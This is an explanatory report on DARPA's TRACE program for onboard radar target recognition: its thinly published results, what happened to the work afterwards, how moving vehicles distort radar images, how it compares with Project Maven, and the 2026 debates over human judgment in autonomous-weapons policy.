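For FY 2017, DARPA reported that its algorithms had learned to classify new targets with "significantly-reduced measured training data", but it did not say how much less data they used. It had planned to evaluate how quickly the algorithms learned, but published no result. It also tested them on denied targets with little or no training data, and reported that it had carried out the evaluation but not whether the algorithms succeeded. Elsewhere in the same list, DARPA described things as "demonstrated", though the difference in wording may mean nothing.

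The hardware fell somewhat behind schedule in 2017. In May, DARPA still planned to complete the design of a flightworthy processor and begin building it before the end of September. By its next report, DARPA had completed a preliminary design review, which normally comes before detailed design. The software was further along, and DARPA demonstrated it on embedded hardware in an OMS environment.

The team caught up in FY 2018. It built a flightworthy, low-power prototype that ran the recognition software in real time. It then tested the software in a system integration laboratory for a tactical radar, where engineers can connect new equipment to the radar's own hardware and software on the ground. After checking the prototype in the air, the team carried out a flight demonstration. The demonstration most likely took place between February 2018, when it was still planned, and September, the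 end of the fiscal year for which DARPA listed it as done.

The solicitation had called for this demonstration, which took place roughly on schedule. It shows that the software ran on a small processor aboard an aircraft, but not how well it recognized targets, because DARPA did not publish the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. DARPA also did not name the aircraft or the radar. The number and types of targets, the use of decoys and the power draw of the flight hardware are also unpublished.

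The location of the flight would be especially useful to know. If the aircraft flew over the same test range where the team had collected its training images, the network could have benefited from having seen the terrain before, as networks do on MSTAR. Unfamiliar terrain would have been a much harder test. The location also affects false alarms, since an empty desert range has few trucks or buildings to confuse with a missile launcher.

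For FY 2019, DARPA initially planned more flights and a laboratory demonstration with a new radar mode. By March 2019, it expected to have little more than a third of the money it had requested, and the new mode was no longer in the plan. The flights remained, along with an extension to a cloud system at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. DARPA had also added more algorithm work aimed at "significantly reducing training data requirements". It had reported success on that goal two years earlier, but the FY 2017 results were evidently not good enough to end the work.

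No public account confirms that the additional flights took place. Deep Learning Analytics' contract was due to end around December 2018, so the company would have needed an extension to take part in any later flights. DARPA's *TRACE* page lists the program as complete and gives no results.

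## Transition and place in military AI targeting, 2017–2026

### Where the work went

The clearest result of TRACE is a team. General Dynamics Mission Systems bought Deep Learning Analytics on March 1, 2019, about two months after the firm's TRACE contract was due to end. In General Dynamics Mission Systems' *General Dynamics Acquires Deep Learning Analytics* (2019), the company's president, Chris Brady, said the five-year-old firm specialized in running deep learning on "small, power-efficient appliances and mobile devices". The firm's first government contract was with DARPA, which paid it to develop that skill.

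The team became a "center of excellence" inside the larger company. General Dynamics Mission Systems lists the team's prizes, including first place among American entrants in the 2018 and 2019 iNaturalist contests, in which software distinguishes similar species in photographs. Success with photographs is poor evidence of success with radar images, though telling a T-62 tank from a T-72 is a related problem.

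DARPA also planned to extend its ATR work to Scale, a system at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) that runs image-processing software automatically on a cluster of computers. The TRACE software, designed so that an aircraft would not need a ground station, would instead search stored images for analysts, without a power limit of 10 or 20 watts. The plan dates from the program's last funded year, and no public account confirms that the work was finished.

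Two years later the NGA was still buying research on the same task. On April 14, 2021, it awarded Leidos $2,577,805 for "Automated Target Detection" in radar images, according to SAM Daily (2021), which republishes federal contract notices. The award suggests that the NGA had no finished product it was satisfied with, but it doesn't prove the TRACE extension failed, since agencies often pay for several approaches.

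The third path is the only one in which DARPA itself described a new program as a continuation. It said that Cross-Domain Multi-Modality Sensing and Targeting built on its ATR work, which very probably means TRACE but could include other research under the same budget line. Using more than one kind of sensor ("multi-modality") helps against decoys, because a dummy launcher whose metal corners look right on radar may have no warm engine for an infrared camera to detect.

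The public record of TRACE ends with a flight demonstration. DARPA does not name any military service that took over the program, and there is no public evidence that any aircraft carries its software or processor in regular service. The armed forces might keep such a transition secret, and parts of the software could be in use under another name.

### Radar recognition after TRACE

The plan for TRACE's flight demonstration called for parked targets. In July 2020, the DARPA office that had run TRACE invited proposals for Moving Target Recognition (MTR), a program to address moving targets, which TRACE had not done. No source describes MTR as a descendant of TRACE.

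Synthetic aperture radar can show a moving vehicle in the wrong place. The radar works out an object's cross-range position from how fast the distance to it changes as the aircraft flies by. For a stationary object x meters along the flight path from the center of the scene, the distance R changes at a rate of about Vx/R, where V is the aircraft's speed. A vehicle driving toward the radar at speed v adds v to that rate. The software treats everything on the ground as stationary, so it misplaces the vehicle by about Rv/V.

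A truck moving toward the radar at 1 m/s appears 250 m from its true position when the radar is 50 km away on an aircraft flying at 200 m/s. The truck may appear on top of a wood or a row of houses, and the classifier then receives an image chip that mixes the truck with the trees or houses.

A vehicle driving parallel to the aircraft causes a different error. Its distance from the radar changes at a rate that drifts during the collection, which smears the vehicle over about 2vT meters, where v is its speed and T is the collection time. An image with 0.3 m resolution at 50 km takes 12.5 seconds to collect at that aircraft speed, so a truck moving at 1 m/s leaves a streak about 25 m long. The streak covers more than 80 resolution cells and destroys the pattern of bright spots a recognizer relies on.

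Radars can pick out fast vehicles by the frequency shift of their echoes. A slow vehicle's shift is so small that it falls within the spread of frequencies returned by the ground. Defense Daily's *Contract Award Centauri LLC Chantilly Virginia* therefore stresses slow vehicles "whose SAR signatures are superimposed on clutter". The contractor had to develop ways to detect such vehicles, find their true positions and produce a usable image of each.

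That contract, worth $11.1 million, went to Centauri, a KBR subsidiary, with work to finish by January 30, 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Centauri gains role in DARPA target recognition programme*. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled the award for DARPA, as it had for TRACE. BAE Systems and a Utah State University laboratory joined later, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems, Utah State, to develop algorithms that recognize moving targets* said the project would include flights to collect test data. As with TRACE, no detection or false-alarm rates have surfaced.

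The Air Force also kept funding work that sounds much like TRACE. ASDNews' *BAE Selected to Advance Autonomous Technology for Automatic* (2022) reported that in June 2022 the Air Force gave BAE Systems $7.8 million to combine data from several sensors and identify mobile targets "in contested environments", including camouflaged ones. The announcement does not connect the work to TRACE, but the Air Force would have had less reason to fund another attempt within four years of the flight if TRACE had solved the problem to the laboratory's satisfaction.

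DARPA has also funded research on using AI to synthesize SAR training images. Synthetic images of a denied target must still accurately show details that no one has measured.

Public researchers have meanwhile gained harder tests. ATRNet-STAR, released in 2025, has about 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types, more than ten times as many images as MSTAR. It is the set on which Shaya's networks misidentified most vehicles in unfamiliar scenes. An aircraft could make several passes and combine the network's identifications by vote, but this helps only if the errors differ from pass to pass. A network that misidentifies a vehicle because of the surrounding rubble will probably do so again from the next angle.

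Computing power looks like a smaller problem than accuracy on new terrain. The 2016 prototype may already have been fast enough, while the published results from 2026 leave a lot of room for improvement in accuracy. Classified systems may be more accurate because their developers have more images of the relevant vehicles, but outsiders cannot check this.

### TRACE and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, is much better known than TRACE. Its first job was to find and label objects in drone video, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. It drew public attention in 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's part in it and Google decided not to renew its contract.

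Both projects applied neural networks to images from aircraft, and they overlapped for more than two years. Their software had to work in quite different conditions.

| | TRACE | Project Maven at its start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Synthetic aperture radar | Video cameras on drones |
| Where the software runs | On the aircraft, next to the radar | On computers on the ground |
| User | Crew of a strike or surveillance aircraft | Intelligence analysts |
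| Time available | Seconds to minutes, while the aircraft is in range | Often long enough to replay the video |
| Training images | Few or none for some targets | A large archive of drone video |

Maven's developers had an easier start in nearly every row of the table. An analyst can see at once that the software has labeled a cow as a truck, and can correct it. Radar images are hard to interpret even for trained people, so a pilot can't easily overrule the software's label for a patch of bright dots. Maven could also tolerate more errors at first, because a false alarm wasted only a little of an analyst's time.

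The difference in purpose has since narrowed. Maven grew into a wider system that combines many sources of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Its users are still mostly on the ground, but its output now informs decisions to strike much more directly.

### AI targeting in 2026

By 2026, the debate had shifted from whether software can find targets to how fast people approve the targets it finds. On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). In March, Military Times had reported that a deadly strike on a school in Iran was raising concerns about the Pentagon's AI targeting effort, though that report alone is not evidence that software picked the school.

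The Pentagon is also reorganizing around machines that carry their own sensors and weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a deadline of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander and a date of October 1, 2027, for the command's first operational capability. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no such law.

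The command is supposed to field large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. This makes TRACE's old constraints more pressing, because a cheap drone has less room and power for a computer than a fighter does, and thousands of drones cannot each have an analyst and a reliable radio link. Some recognition will therefore have to happen on board. Whether the drone may then fire is a separate decision under different rules.

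### Recognition and the decision to fire

TRACE was meant to output a list of vehicle types and positions. Someone still had to decide whether to attack, which depends on facts that a recognizer does not supply. Both Russia and Ukraine use T-72 tanks, so the type alone does not distinguish friend from enemy. A real launcher may be abandoned or parked beside a hospital, or its crew may be trying to surrender.

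The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The edition that took effect on January 25, 2023, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new edition dropped the word "human" before "operator" in this definition, but defined an operator as a person.

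A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive lets such a weapon identify possible targets and point them out, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. TRACE, as DARPA described it, fits this category. A missile that used the same recognition software to search an area and dive on the first match would be autonomous.

The critics' strongest point is that on-board recognition is the hard part of building a weapon that selects its own targets, and that comparatively little engineering remains once it exists. The reply is that the directive regulates that remaining step. It requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that they do not pick new targets if communications fail. DARPA wanted recognition on the aircraft because communications might be jammed, so this requirement would matter a great deal for an unmanned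 system derived from TRACE.

The directive's 2023 text requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for every shot, though officials have misunderstood this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an army colonel developing counter-drone technology who thought the policy forbade uses that it expressly exempts from senior review.

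DARPA's wish for software that learns new targets quickly from few images is in tension with a clause in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The clause, as archived by AGORA, requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. Adding a target would be an ordinary update in a semi-autonomous system, but in an autonomous weapon it could require another senior review. Having only a few images would also make the new target hard to test.

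### What an operator adds

Supporters can point to human mistakes. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, authorized his men to fire during a 2009 battle in Afghanistan after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. Another benefit is keeping pilots out of range of air defenses, which does not require the software to outperform a person.

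Ramos nevertheless wants AI to inform such decisions but never make them. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, but that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer what people intend, which statistical matching cannot do. This argument is weaker for TRACE's targets, because a missile launcher is a military object whatever its crew intends. However, TRACE was meant for cluttered places, unlike the open sky or sea.

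False alarms can limit how much protection a human check gives. At Lincoln Laboratory's best detection and false-alarm rates, a search of 1,000 square kilometers containing ten targets would list eight of them along with 100 false ones. A pilot who spent ten seconds checking each would need 18 minutes, and would probably switch the software off instead.

If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, the list would have eight real targets and one false one. An operator who has often seen the software be right would have good reason to approve its reports quickly, and one approved strike in nine would hit the wrong thing. So over-trust becomes a bigger danger as the software improves, at least until it is nearly perfect. A second sensor or a slower procedure would help, but both would use some of the time that on-board recognition was meant to save.

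Adversaries may also cause errors deliberately. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and he also asked about targeting recommendations. Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could trigger such incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", and that allies might then withdraw basing or overflight rights. A few metal plates can make a truck stand out on radar, but making a good classifier mistake it for a specific vehicle would take more skill.

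### The directive under revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and called for annual reviews after that. It also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no version newer than the 2023 edition has come to light.

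The human-judgment requirement may already be weaker than that edition suggests. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, concluded in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon AI memo in January had "apparently" removed it. Omitting the requirement from a memo would not by itself cancel the standing directive, however. Outsiders have trouble settling the matter because, as DefenseScoop observed, the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

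The January instructions also required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then penalized the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That dispute concerned general-purpose models, whose makers have many other customers. Contractors build recognizers like TRACE's for the military from the start, so a vendor's terms of use are unlikely to restrict how they are used. The directive and Congress matter more, and by mid-2026 a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

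Analysts disagree about what the revision should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers could then examine a recognizer like TRACE's even if it remained classed as a decision aid. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the present categories and tighten their wording, since people already confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

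The wider CSIS definition usefully covers the stage where most of the errors in this history arose, but it would also bring much ordinary software under weapons review, including tools that only sort images for analysts. The Pentagon is also under pressure to move quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defense leaders think the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, while a growing number of other states want to regulate or ban them.
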